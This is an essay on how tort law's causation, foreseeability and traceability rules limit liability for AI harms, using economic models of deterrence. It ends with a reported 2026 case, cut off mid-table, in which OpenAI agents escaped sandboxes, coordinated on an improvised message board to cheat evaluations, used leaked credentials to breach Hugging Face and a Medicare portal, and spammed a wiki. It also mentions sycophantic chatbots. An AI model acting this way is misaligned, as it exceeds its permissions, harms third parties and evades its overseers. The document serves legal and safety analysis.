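# Causation and traceability limits on tort liability for harms from AI dispositions

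## What must a person prove to win a tort suit, and what is an AI disposition?

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them and collect money in compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, developed by judges case by case, so the rules vary somewhat from state to state. It covers AI companies by default. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and that no legislature has to extend this duty to a new industry. The prospect of paying damages should also make companies more careful before any harm occurs. What a claimant has to prove determines whether companies have a reason to correct an AI model's underlying tendencies or only the accidents that lead to lawsuits.

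### The elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. A negligence claim has five elements: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury.

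*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical accident that can illustrate all of them. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, controls the appliances in a house over the internet. While the resident is asleep, the agent switches on the electric stove. Something nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. Suppose for simplicity that one company trained and sold the agent, so there is no doubt about whom to sue.

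A judge first decides, as a question of law, whether the company owed this resident a duty of care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) considers this step a formality in most negligence cases because modern courts define the duty broadly. Abungu thinks AI cases will be different, for reasons given below.

The jury usually decides whether there was a breach. It asks whether the company took the care that a reasonable person in its position would have taken, given how likely an injury was, how bad it could be and what precautions were available. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know about a common safety technique. Doing what its competitors do is also no defense if the whole industry is lax. In the stove case, the parties might argue about whether the agent should have asked for permission before heating anything.

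Factual cause means but-for cause, a cause without which the harm would not have happened. Choi notes that the mere use of an AI system will often establish this, and here there would have been no fire without the agent. But the resident's complaint is about a missing precaution, so the resident has to show that the precaution would have prevented the fire. An essay in Noema that argues for heavier AI liability identifies this requirement as a weakness of current law. A permission step, for example, might have changed nothing if the resident habitually tapped "yes" to every request from the agent.

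Proximate cause bars liability for harms too remote from, or unrelated to, the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant should have foreseen. As Abungu explains, a claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange, or the victim was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Burns from an unattended stove easily meet this requirement. A motorist three streets away who hit a wall when the fire engine's siren startled him would find it much harder to prove proximate cause against the AI company.

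Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the law recognises, such as burns. If the resident had woken up and switched the stove off in time, there would be no negligence claim, however alarming the episode. Courts are also reluctant to compensate lost money or emotional distress without physical injury. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a customer. Under ordinary negligence doctrine, the customer would recover nothing from the developer, because the duty to avoid causing purely economic loss is narrow.

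The resident must prove these things by a "preponderance of the evidence". The model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explains this as "more probably true than not true", which means a probability above 50 percent. If the jury finds a 40 percent chance that a permission step would have prevented the fire, it must find for the company. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, the resident has met the burden on that element and can ordinarily recover the whole loss, with no reduction for the remaining doubt.

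### Strict liability and product liability

Strict liability removes the element of breach, so a defendant must pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. The classic cases involve wild animals and explosives. The resident would no longer have to identify a missing precaution, which would also make factual cause easier to prove, since it would be enough to show that the agent started the fire. The resident would still have to prove proximate cause and injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most capable AI systems could conceivably count as an "abnormally dangerous activity" subject to strict liability. They add that courts rarely add to the list of such activities and usually decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's possession. The rule therefore seems unlikely to cover a household agent that the company has already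 sold.

In product liability, the claimant must show a defect in the product instead of a breach, and must show that the defect caused the injury. As Choi notes, most of this regime, though often called strict, now relies on ideas of reasonableness that resemble negligence, and a design defect (a flaw in the product's plan, which every unit shares) may be hard to prove in an opaque trained model. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, and observes that product liability would in any case not cover harms that arise without a commercial sale, such as when a company uses a model only internally or a thief copies it.

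### Deadlines

A claimant who can prove everything may still lose by suing too late. A statute of limitations sets a period for suing, which normally starts when the claim arises. For harms that take years to show, many legislatures and courts have adopted a discovery rule, under which the period starts when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. A statute of repose sets an absolute cut-off that runs from the defendant's last wrongful act, so it can expire before the victim has been hurt.

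The US Supreme Court had to distinguish statutes of limitations from statutes of repose in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014, reproduced by FindLaw). CTS had stored industrial chemicals at its electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, and sold the site in 1987. In 2009 people who owned parts of the land or lived next to it learned from the Environmental Protection Agency that their well water was contaminated, and in 2011 they sued. A federal statute applied the discovery rule to their claim, so they met the state's three-year limitation period. But North Carolina also had a ten-year statute of repose, and the Court held that the federal statute did not override it. Their right to sue had therefore ended in 1997, twelve years before they learned of the contamination. The state has since exempted groundwater contamination from the statute of repose (Barclay 2015), but the exemption does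 not cover other kinds of slow harm.

European law has the same structure with different time limits. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026, a claimant has three years to sue after becoming aware of the damage, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *New directive on liability for defective products*. The claimant must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market. That limit rises to 25 years if medical evidence shows that the symptoms of a personal injury are slow to emerge, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The longer period therefore doesn't help someone whose slow-emerging loss is financial.

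This matters a good deal for an AI system whose effects nobody notices for a decade, but not for the stove fire, because the resident knows that same night what happened and roughly why. It is also unclear what a court would treat as the developer's "last act" when the developer revises a model every few weeks.

### Dispositions and incidents

A disposition is a trained model's tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The model can have the tendency before it ever acts on it, just as a wine glass is fragile before it breaks. An incident is a particular event, such as the stove fire, with a date, a place and usually a victim. The disposition behind the fire might be a tendency to act on calendar entries without checking whether anyone is awake, which could also lead the agent to run a bath or open the garage door. If a company blocks the agent's access to the stove, it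 prevents another stove fire but doesn't change the tendency.

A chatbot that flatters its users illustrates the distinction. Suppose a developer trained it partly on users' ratings, users gave higher marks to answers that agreed with them, and the finished model now endorses people's beliefs and plans more warmly than the facts warrant. That disposition could lead to very different outcomes. It might harm thousands of people slightly, as when one keeps a weak business going for another month and another never asks for a second medical opinion. Few of them would have any reason to suspect the chatbot. Or it might gravely harm one person. Ramakrishnan discusses a chatbot that validates a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is conspiring to kill him, after which he kills her, and a suit that a bank filed against OpenAI in December 2025 makes similar allegations. Or the model might have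 harmed nobody so far, because no user that vulnerable has talked to it yet. An engineer who could read the model's tendencies directly would find the same fault in all three cases, but a lawyer would see a serious claim only in the killing.

Tort law responds to harmful events, while alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, concerns tendencies that may not yet have produced one. Choi compares risky conduct without injury to running a red light and hitting nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but no one has a negligence claim. Similarly, no one has a negligence claim over a model that has injured no one but has hidden misalignment, a disposition to act against the intentions of developers or users that ordinary use and testing have not revealed. Because the disposition is undetected, there is no equivalent of the ticket either. The law can impose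 liability for a traceable failure, meaning a harmful event that a victim can notice, date and link to a particular AI system and company. If companies pay only for such failures, they may have little reason to look for anything else.

### How hard is foreseeability?

Even when there is a victim and a known defendant, scholars disagree about whether misalignment makes proximate cause especially difficult to prove. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, sorts AI risks into misuse, capability failures (the system malfunctions) and alignment failures (the system has different goals from the ones people gave it). She sees little difficulty with the first two. For alignment failures, she argues, foreseeability depends on how generally the court describes the risk. For example, a home agent might misread a dinner invitation from another time zone, turn on the stove at the wrong time and start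 a fire. The fire was foreseeable if the court describes the risk as an agent operating a dangerous appliance at the wrong time, but not if it describes the risk as this agent misreading the invitation.

Lior wants courts to choose the general description because AI companies know about the alignment problem and sell their products anyway, and the narrow description would let them plead the problem itself as a defence. She thinks the law already allows this, since the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American doctrine, leaves the matter to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. Choi similarly argues that the precise manner of injury is unimportant if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, and he is not persuaded that the model should be treated as an independent actor that breaks the causal chain. According to Abungu, Herbosch's *Liability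 for AI Agents* (2025) also holds that a foreseeable category of harm is enough.

Others are more doubtful. Huberman suggests that the harmful effects of learning machines may be untraceable to any wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu cites, asks how a "reasonable person" could be expected to foresee what a system's builders could not. Abraham and Sharkey partly answer this in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), arguing that many of the apparent "black-box" obstacles disappear once courts apply objective standards to the company's conduct and the product's design, without asking how the model reached its decision. That helps with breach and defect, but less clearly with proximate cause, where someone still has to choose how generally to describe the harm. Lior argues for a general description mostly on grounds of fairness and deterrence, and concedes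 that it is unclear what courts will do. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable simply because they think liability would be unfair.

Abungu accepts much of Lior's position but thinks duty is the main obstacle. Juries normally decide proximate cause and, in Abungu's view, give both sides a fair chance, but a judge decides duty and can end the case before trial. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question, whereas New York courts look closely at the particular facts. Abungu gives the example of a hospital scheduling agent that wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies as a result. Under a fact-specific duty test, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data, and might win without a trial. Choi may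 be right that duty is a non-issue in most negligence cases, but this could still happen in a novel one.

Abungu would have judges treat personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable at the duty stage, and leave the details to the jury. Abungu argues that opacity results from "abstraction choices", because developers could have used simpler and more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but preferred performance. However, no decision tree can hold a conversation or write software, so for products that do these things, the developers' choice was whether to sell them at all. That choice may be enough for tort law. But the proposal covers only personal injury, so it would exclude most of the people who lost a little money because of the flattering chatbot.

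Few court decisions exist to test any of these views against. When the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project began in 2024, its reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said there was not yet enough case law to restate. The project, too, is limited to bodily injury and property damage.

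## Why would some AI harms escape suit, and what would that reward?

With so few rulings to go on, the argument that tort law will neglect hidden misalignment rests mainly on economic theory, much of which appeared decades before anyone sold an AI agent. It has three premises:

1. Some of the harm that AI systems cause has a much lower probability of suit than the rest, meaning a lower chance of ending in a payment by the party that caused it.
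2. Liability makes a company spend on preventing a harm only as far as the spending reduces the payments it expects to make.
3. The measures that prevent visible failures do little to prevent hidden ones.

If all three are true, liability leads companies to fix traceable failures but gives them almost no reason to fix hidden misalignment. Economists developed the reasoning for the first two by studying accidents in general. The third is about AI models and how developers repair them, which economics can't settle.

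### Liability compared with regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability has the advantage where companies know more about their risks than officials do. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check everyone. Regulation has the advantage where an injurer could not pay for all the harm or might never be sued.

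There seem to be reasons both for and against relying on liability for advanced AI. Gabriel Weil, a Touro law professor who wants liability to play a large role, argues in the April 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. He doubts that officials could write rules that reliably make the systems safe. But an AI company might cause more harm than it could pay for, or harm that nobody traces back to it.

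A companion model makes the effect of escaping suit precise. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lets an injurer spend an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the injurer minimises the total of the two costs, *x + p(x)h*. But if victims sue only with probability *q*, and the injurer has assets of *y*, the injurer will instead minimise

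*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

A company with assets *y* that has probability *q* of being sued for a harm *h* takes the care that would be right for a harm of size *q · min(h, y)*. If its assets are ample and the probability of suit is 1 percent, it treats a $100,000 harm like a $1,000 one.

A lower probability of suit can increase the chance of an accident by more than the drop in spending on care suggests. The figures in Shavell's numerical example imply an accident probability of *e* to the power −0.1*x*, where *x* is spending on care in dollars. On that formula, an injurer who could do $100,000 of harm and was certain to face suit would spend about $92, leaving a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. If the probability of suit were 1 percent, it would spend about $46, half as much, and the chance of an accident would be 1 in 100.

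In this model, a regulator can order a level of care whatever the probability of suit. But it can't tell which companies could do $10,000 of harm and which could do $100,000, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is $86.12 in the example. Liability alone is better than this standard when companies have $70,000 in assets and face a 65 percent probability of suit, but worse when they have $60,000 and face a 50 percent probability. Using both liability and regulation is often best. The standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of suit leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. But when the probability of suit is low enough, adding liability to regulation has no benefit.

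The model has two limitations when applied to AI. It gives each injurer a single probability of being sued, but an AI company may face a high probability for kitchen fires and a very low one for slightly bad advice. It also assumes that the regulator can specify and enforce adequate care. Nobody is yet sure what counts as adequate care for hidden misalignment, so weak liability does not by itself show that regulation would do better.

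### Four ways to escape a suit

In Shavell's example of an ordinary tort, a man chops down a tree in his backyard and it hits his neighbor's garage, so it is clear who caused the damage. Shavell contrasts this with a case of lung cancer that might come from the victim's workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Health and environmental harms often escape suit, he writes, because they are hard to trace, appear only after a long time, or are so dispersed that no single victim would find a suit worthwhile. Weil adds in the AXRP interview that victims may not know that the defendant caused their harm or, in an extreme case, that anything happened to them at all.

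Each of these could easily occur with AI. Suppose a shopping assistant tends to recommend slightly overpriced goods, costing two million customers $3 each. The total loss is $6 million, but it is so dispersed that no customer would hire a lawyer over it. Delay might protect the developer of a coding assistant that tends to write encryption with a subtle weakness. If a hospital installs software containing that encryption and thieves exploit the weakness nine years later, the developer will have withdrawn the model long before.

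Attribution is a separate problem when several companies' systems contribute to the same harm. Suppose trading agents from a dozen companies all sell at once in response to the same news, and a pension fund loses a tenth of its value. The fund knows exactly what it lost and when. But prices would have fallen almost as far if any one agent had not sold, so the fund would struggle to show that any single company was a but-for cause. Finally, a hiring model might mark down applicants who once took sick leave. A rejected applicant who receives only a polite email has no reason to suspect a wrong.

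A harm leads to a payment only if the victim notices it, suspects an AI system, identifies the company, decides that a claim is worth the trouble, and then wins or settles. If each of these five steps had a 50 percent chance, independently of the others, about 3 percent of harms would lead to a payment.

Other legal scholars also think much AI harm is of this kind. Kaminski writes in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI harms tend to be systemic, occur at scale and raise problems of causation, and that some are still only risks of future harm. Kaminski thinks these features count against liability and in favor of regulation. Kolt (2024) argues that the organizations building AI do not bear the costs of diffuse harms to society, so they have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards. These judgments concern AI harms as a class and are hard to quantify, because measuring the probability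 of suit would require counting the harms that nobody noticed.

### What a company would pay to fix

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that if injurers always pay for the harm they cause, strict liability leads them to take the socially best level of care, because they bear every cost of their decisions. The negligence rule gives the same result if courts set the standard of care correctly. Tort law works less well when injurers expect to pay less than the harm they cause, especially when the shortfall varies widely between harms.

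An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. A company can spend one unit of money to prevent either a visible failure or a hidden one.

| | Visible failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted by one unit of spending | 4 | 10 |
| Probability of suit | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Liability saved | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Company's gain after the cost of 1 | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Society's gain after the cost of 1 | +3 | +9 |

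The company fixes only the visible failure, although fixing the hidden one would do two and a half times as much good. Fixing the hidden failure would pay for itself only if the probability of suit rose above 0.1 or, with the probability still at 0.01, if each unit of spending averted more than 100 units of hidden harm. If the company could afford only one fix, it would choose the hidden failure only if the probability of suit exceeded 0.2.

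A company can also reduce its expected liability by making harms harder to trace. Suppose the visible failure does 40 units of harm and the probability of suit is 0.5, so the company expects to pay 20. Spending one unit on safety averts 4 units of harm and reduces expected liability by 2. If the company could instead spend that unit on lowering the probability of suit to 0.4, it would reduce expected liability by 4 without making anyone safer. It might do this by keeping fewer records or by not running tests whose results could help a plaintiff.

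Companies have other reasons to care about hidden failures. They worry about their reputation, their staff may insist on safety work, and their executives would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Weil grants that last point in the interview but answers that destroying the world would still be orders of magnitude less bad for the company than for the world. The example shows what the threat of liability adds to these other motives, which is a good deal for the visible failure and almost nothing for the hidden one. It doesn't predict what an AI company will do.

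### Rewarding only what someone can measure

In the example, liability does not help prevent the hidden failure, but it does not make it more likely either. It could make it more likely if the two kinds of safety work compete for the same people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) studies the equivalent problem in employment, where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

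Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If teachers have limited time and attention, a bonus for test scores makes them teach more basic skills and less of everything else. In the formula for the best bonus, the numerator is

*B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)*.

Here *B₁* is the value of a little more effort on the measured task and *B₂* the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. *C₁₂* is the rate at which one task gets harder for the teacher as the teacher does more of the other, and *C₂₂*, which is positive, is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete, *C₁₂* is positive and the employer should reduce the bonus. If the tasks are perfect substitutes and the employer wants some of both, the best bonus is zero. But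 if working on one task makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative and the employer should increase the bonus.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), cites a scandal at Wells Fargo as an example of what strong but misaligned incentives can do. Some of the bank's managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

Liability rewards AI companies for preventing traceable failures. Suppose a company has a fixed number of safety researchers, perhaps because few people can do the work, and has so far divided them between visible and hidden failures for its own reasons. With the numbers in the table, moving one unit of effort from hidden to visible failures lowers the company's expected liability by 1.9 but raises total harm by 6. Stronger liability would encourage this shift and so increase total harm. The effect is weaker if the company can hire more researchers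 at the going rate, because the two tasks then compete much less for staff.

However, the analogy doesn't support abolishing liability. In the model, an employer can drop the bonus because people willingly do some work without one. It would be optimistic to expect every AI company to work on hidden misalignment just because nobody could sue it over visible failures, and the people who suffered burns would lose their compensation. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other recommendations seem more useful: giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and using restrictions on what workers may do in place of rewards when performance is hard to assess. An AI company could have a separate team for hidden misalignment, with a budget that does not depend on lawsuits, or a regulator could require the work directly, though it would again need a way to know what to require.

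### Multiplying the damages

Economists' standard remedy for a low probability of suit is to make injurers pay more when they are held liable. If victims sue half the time, the court would double the damages. In general, it would multiply them by one over the probability of suit, so that the expected payment equals the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, treat this as the main economic reason for punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

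In the worked example, the multiplier would be 2 for the visible failure and 100 for the hidden one. A unit spent on the visible failure would then save the company 4, and a unit spent on the hidden one would save it 10. These savings equal the harm averted, so the company would choose to fix both.

But the court needs to know the probability of suit. It can estimate this for a factory that dumps waste at night, if inspectors can work out from the total in the river that they catch the factory about one night in ten. The estimate is much harder to make for harms that victims never noticed. Suppose the court puts the probability for the hidden failure at 0.01 and multiplies damages by 100, but the true figure is 0.001. The company then saves only 1 in expected liability by spending 1 on a fix, so it has no financial reason to fix the problem. If the true figure is lower still, the company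 loses money by fixing it.

Multiplying damages to make up for a low probability of suit doesn't work when that probability is zero. Without a plaintiff, there is no judgment for a court to multiply, and a company that is sure it will never have to pay an award won't be deterred by its size.

A very small probability of suit can also require an award larger than the company can pay, even when the court knows the probability. A hidden harm of $200 million with a 1 percent probability of suit would call for an award of $20 billion. Weil says in the AXRP interview that liability insurance currently tops out at around $10 billion, and a company that goes bankrupt pays only what it has. This limit is the *y* in Shavell's model, and once the award reaches it, a larger multiplier makes no difference.

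Companies can also influence their probability of being punished. *Deterrence and Damages* points out that a defendant who behaves better usually becomes less likely to face punishment, so a multiplier based on each defendant's own probability deters differently from one based on the average. An average would work poorly for AI because a company whose harms were unusually hard to trace would pay the same multiple as its competitors but less often, giving it an advantage.

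American courts have not adopted the idea. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the idea conflicts with existing law, which emphasizes how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was. Weil suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, and are uncomfortable imposing them on a company that may not have been careless.

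### Weil's concession and his reply

Weil's February 2024 post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, nevertheless proposes a related use of punitive damages, charging AI companies for the risk of catastrophes so large that nobody could collect damages afterwards. The plan relies on "warning shots", smaller incidents that resemble a possible catastrophe but leave victims who can sue.

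In the comments, a reader asked for a policy that would not discourage small, early warnings. Weil agreed that there was a "potential Goodhart problem". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. In this case, companies might work hard to eliminate warning shots while doing little about the catastrophic risk. That could be worse than neglect, because without those incidents everyone else would have less reason to suspect the remaining danger.

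Weil proposes varying the punitive damages, so that they are high only where the most cost-effective precautions against the harm that occurred would also reduce the catastrophic risk. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The company might respond by retraining the system to be honest or by installing a filter on messages to patients. If the filter is the more cost-effective way to prevent another lawsuit, punitive damages would be small under Weil's test, because a filter does little to prevent catastrophe. This avoids rewarding the company for installing the filter, but it also gives the company little reason to retrain the system.

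Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, raised a similar difficulty. The plan seems to suit systems that are bad enough to do harm but not capable enough to do it without leaving a trace. Weil replied that even a very capable system might act carelessly because its goals were narrow or short-term, or might try to seize power and fail. He added that a few such cases would be enough, and that in principle just expecting them would be. But he accepted that if companies are confident that warning shots are unlikely, other policies will have to deal with the risk. Weil (2024) also says in *The limits of liability* that liability alone does not effectively solve public-good problems. Research into detecting hidden misalignment is arguably a public good, since once a company publishes a method, its competitors can use it too.

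In the February post, however, Weil expects that many AI harms will be traceable to a specific system that specific people trained and deployed. He contrasts this with climate change, where no flood victim can trace the damage to a particular ton of carbon dioxide. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI similarly describes the anticipated harms as more concentrated and traceable than those of climate change, "though not perfectly so". It concludes that liability is a better fit for AI than a tax, because nobody can readily measure how much risk each company adds.

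Weil is probably right about many harms. The stove fire, the clinical trial and the killing that followed a chatbot's flattery would all leave identifiable victims and a system to blame. But AI harms could be much easier to trace than climate harms and still often escape suit, because climate change is about the hardest case for tort law. The mixture of harms would also change as companies responded to liability. Suppose that 90 of every 100 units of harm are visible at first, and that liability leads companies to eliminate two thirds of the visible harm. The total falls from 100 to 40, which is a large improvement, but the 10 hidden units remain, and their share of the total rises from 10 percent to 25 percent.

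### Shared causes and shared cures

That last calculation assumes that preventing visible failures does nothing about hidden ones. If the same disposition produces both, a company that corrects it to avoid lawsuits over the visible failures might also prevent the hidden ones, even though nobody could sue over them.

But even if one disposition causes both failures in the table, liability may not lead the company to fix the hidden one. Suppose a narrow patch costs 1 and averts 4 units of visible harm, while retraining the model averts the same 4 and also the 10 units of hidden harm. The patch saves the company 2.0 in liability and retraining saves it 2.1, so it will pay at most 0.1 more for retraining, although the extra benefit to society is 10. Liability therefore motivates the company to fix the hidden failure only if fixing both costs at most slightly more than the patch.

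This could happen quite often. The disposition behind the stove fire, for example, could also cause accidents with the bath and the garage door. Three patches would cost 3, so if retraining cost 2.5, the company would retrain just to save money. The more kinds of traceable failure a disposition produces, the stronger the case for correcting the disposition itself.

On the other hand, patches may stay cheap, or a hidden disposition may produce no visible failures at all. Training a model against the failures people notice may also teach it to misbehave only where they are unlikely to notice, in which case pressure from lawsuits would increase the hidden harm. Only experiments on trained models can show how common each outcome is.

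## How were the victims of OpenAI's agents identified in 2026?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restricted environments and used other organizations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI had not told them to do this and learned of much of it only afterwards. The most serious intrusion was into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations. The published accounts show which victims noticed something wrong, which of them suspected an AI system, and how the intrusions were traced to OpenAI.

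### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI runs many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on an internal service asking other agents for it. The service was meant only to supply software packages, but other agents found such notes and added their own, turning it into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed, and an internal team noticed both problems at about that time.

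Two more warnings came before the main intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders connected it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, but the leaders handling the response did not realize that the agents' communication was important. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. In the technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

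### An attack without a known attacker

On 10 July an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users already exposed on the internet, and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. Over the next three days, agents looking for answers to the evaluation broke into the live systems behind Hugging Face's service, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

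Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

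The attack involved 700 agents and might well have succeeded without any particular one of them. Because OpenAI had built and was running them all, a claimant could treat them as a single cause and would not need to show which agent did what. If the agents had belonged to a dozen companies, as in the earlier example of trading agents that all sell at once, the claimant would have faced a serious obstacle.

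Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that it had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose. So even a technically expert victim that investigated at once did not know whom to sue.

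OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators were looking into a separate alert and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. It also said that its own investigators had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

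Hugging Face might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI from the server name alone. But the agents sent some of their traffic through an application that an unrelated customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, so someone following the traffic back could easily have stopped there and blamed the wrong party.

OpenAI's side of the discovery also depended partly on luck. Its investigation began with an alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The technical report describes that activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn of the attack on Hugging Face.

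### What outsiders could find

In one case, researchers outside the company traced the agents' activity. On 4 September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator had begun deleting the agents' pages in June, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. They also found that the posting stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), they took this as evidence that employees had probably learned of the activity and shut it down.

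OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company said it had treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a traditional security incident because of the effects on itself and others, but regarded the wiki posts as misalignment. This classification seems to have made a large difference to what outsiders learned, since OpenAI announced the intrusion within a day of making the connection but said nothing about the wiki posts until the researchers published. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behavior, along with six reports on earlier cases.

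The researchers could trace the edits because a wiki keeps a public record of them. Few of the other affected sites are likely to have a similar record. The wiki case shows that outsiders can sometimes trace an agent's activity without the developer's help, but the damage was mostly clutter and a moderator's time, which would hardly be worth a lawsuit.

### The search through OpenAI's records

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began working backward month by month through the records of its agents' training and testing. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, citing the company's update of 30 September, reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 advanced AI chips to search about 50 petabytes of records. The search cost more than half a million dollars a day, which comes to more than $15 million a month. A broad search picked out possible cases, AI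 systems narrowed them down in three passes, and human investigators examined the rest.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations. Its rule was to notify any organization whose security controls a model had bypassed without authorization, or whose services a model had made less available. Some cases involved exposed credentials and others were "agent spam", or unwanted posts on other people's websites, so the total overstates the number of serious intrusions. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) notes that a recipient had not necessarily lost private data or suffered a breach, since OpenAI also sent notices when it couldn't tell whether information was meant to be public. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face compromise.

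The review also found harm to OpenAI's own users. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the company's statements, reports that by 25 September the review had identified 53 instances in which agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Users probably could not have discovered this on their own.

OpenAI said in the autumn that it expected to send more notices, but it does not seem to have published a newer total by early December.

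### The Medicare portal

The best-documented notification went to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In late November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the notification. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
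|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public; nobody notices |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
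| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

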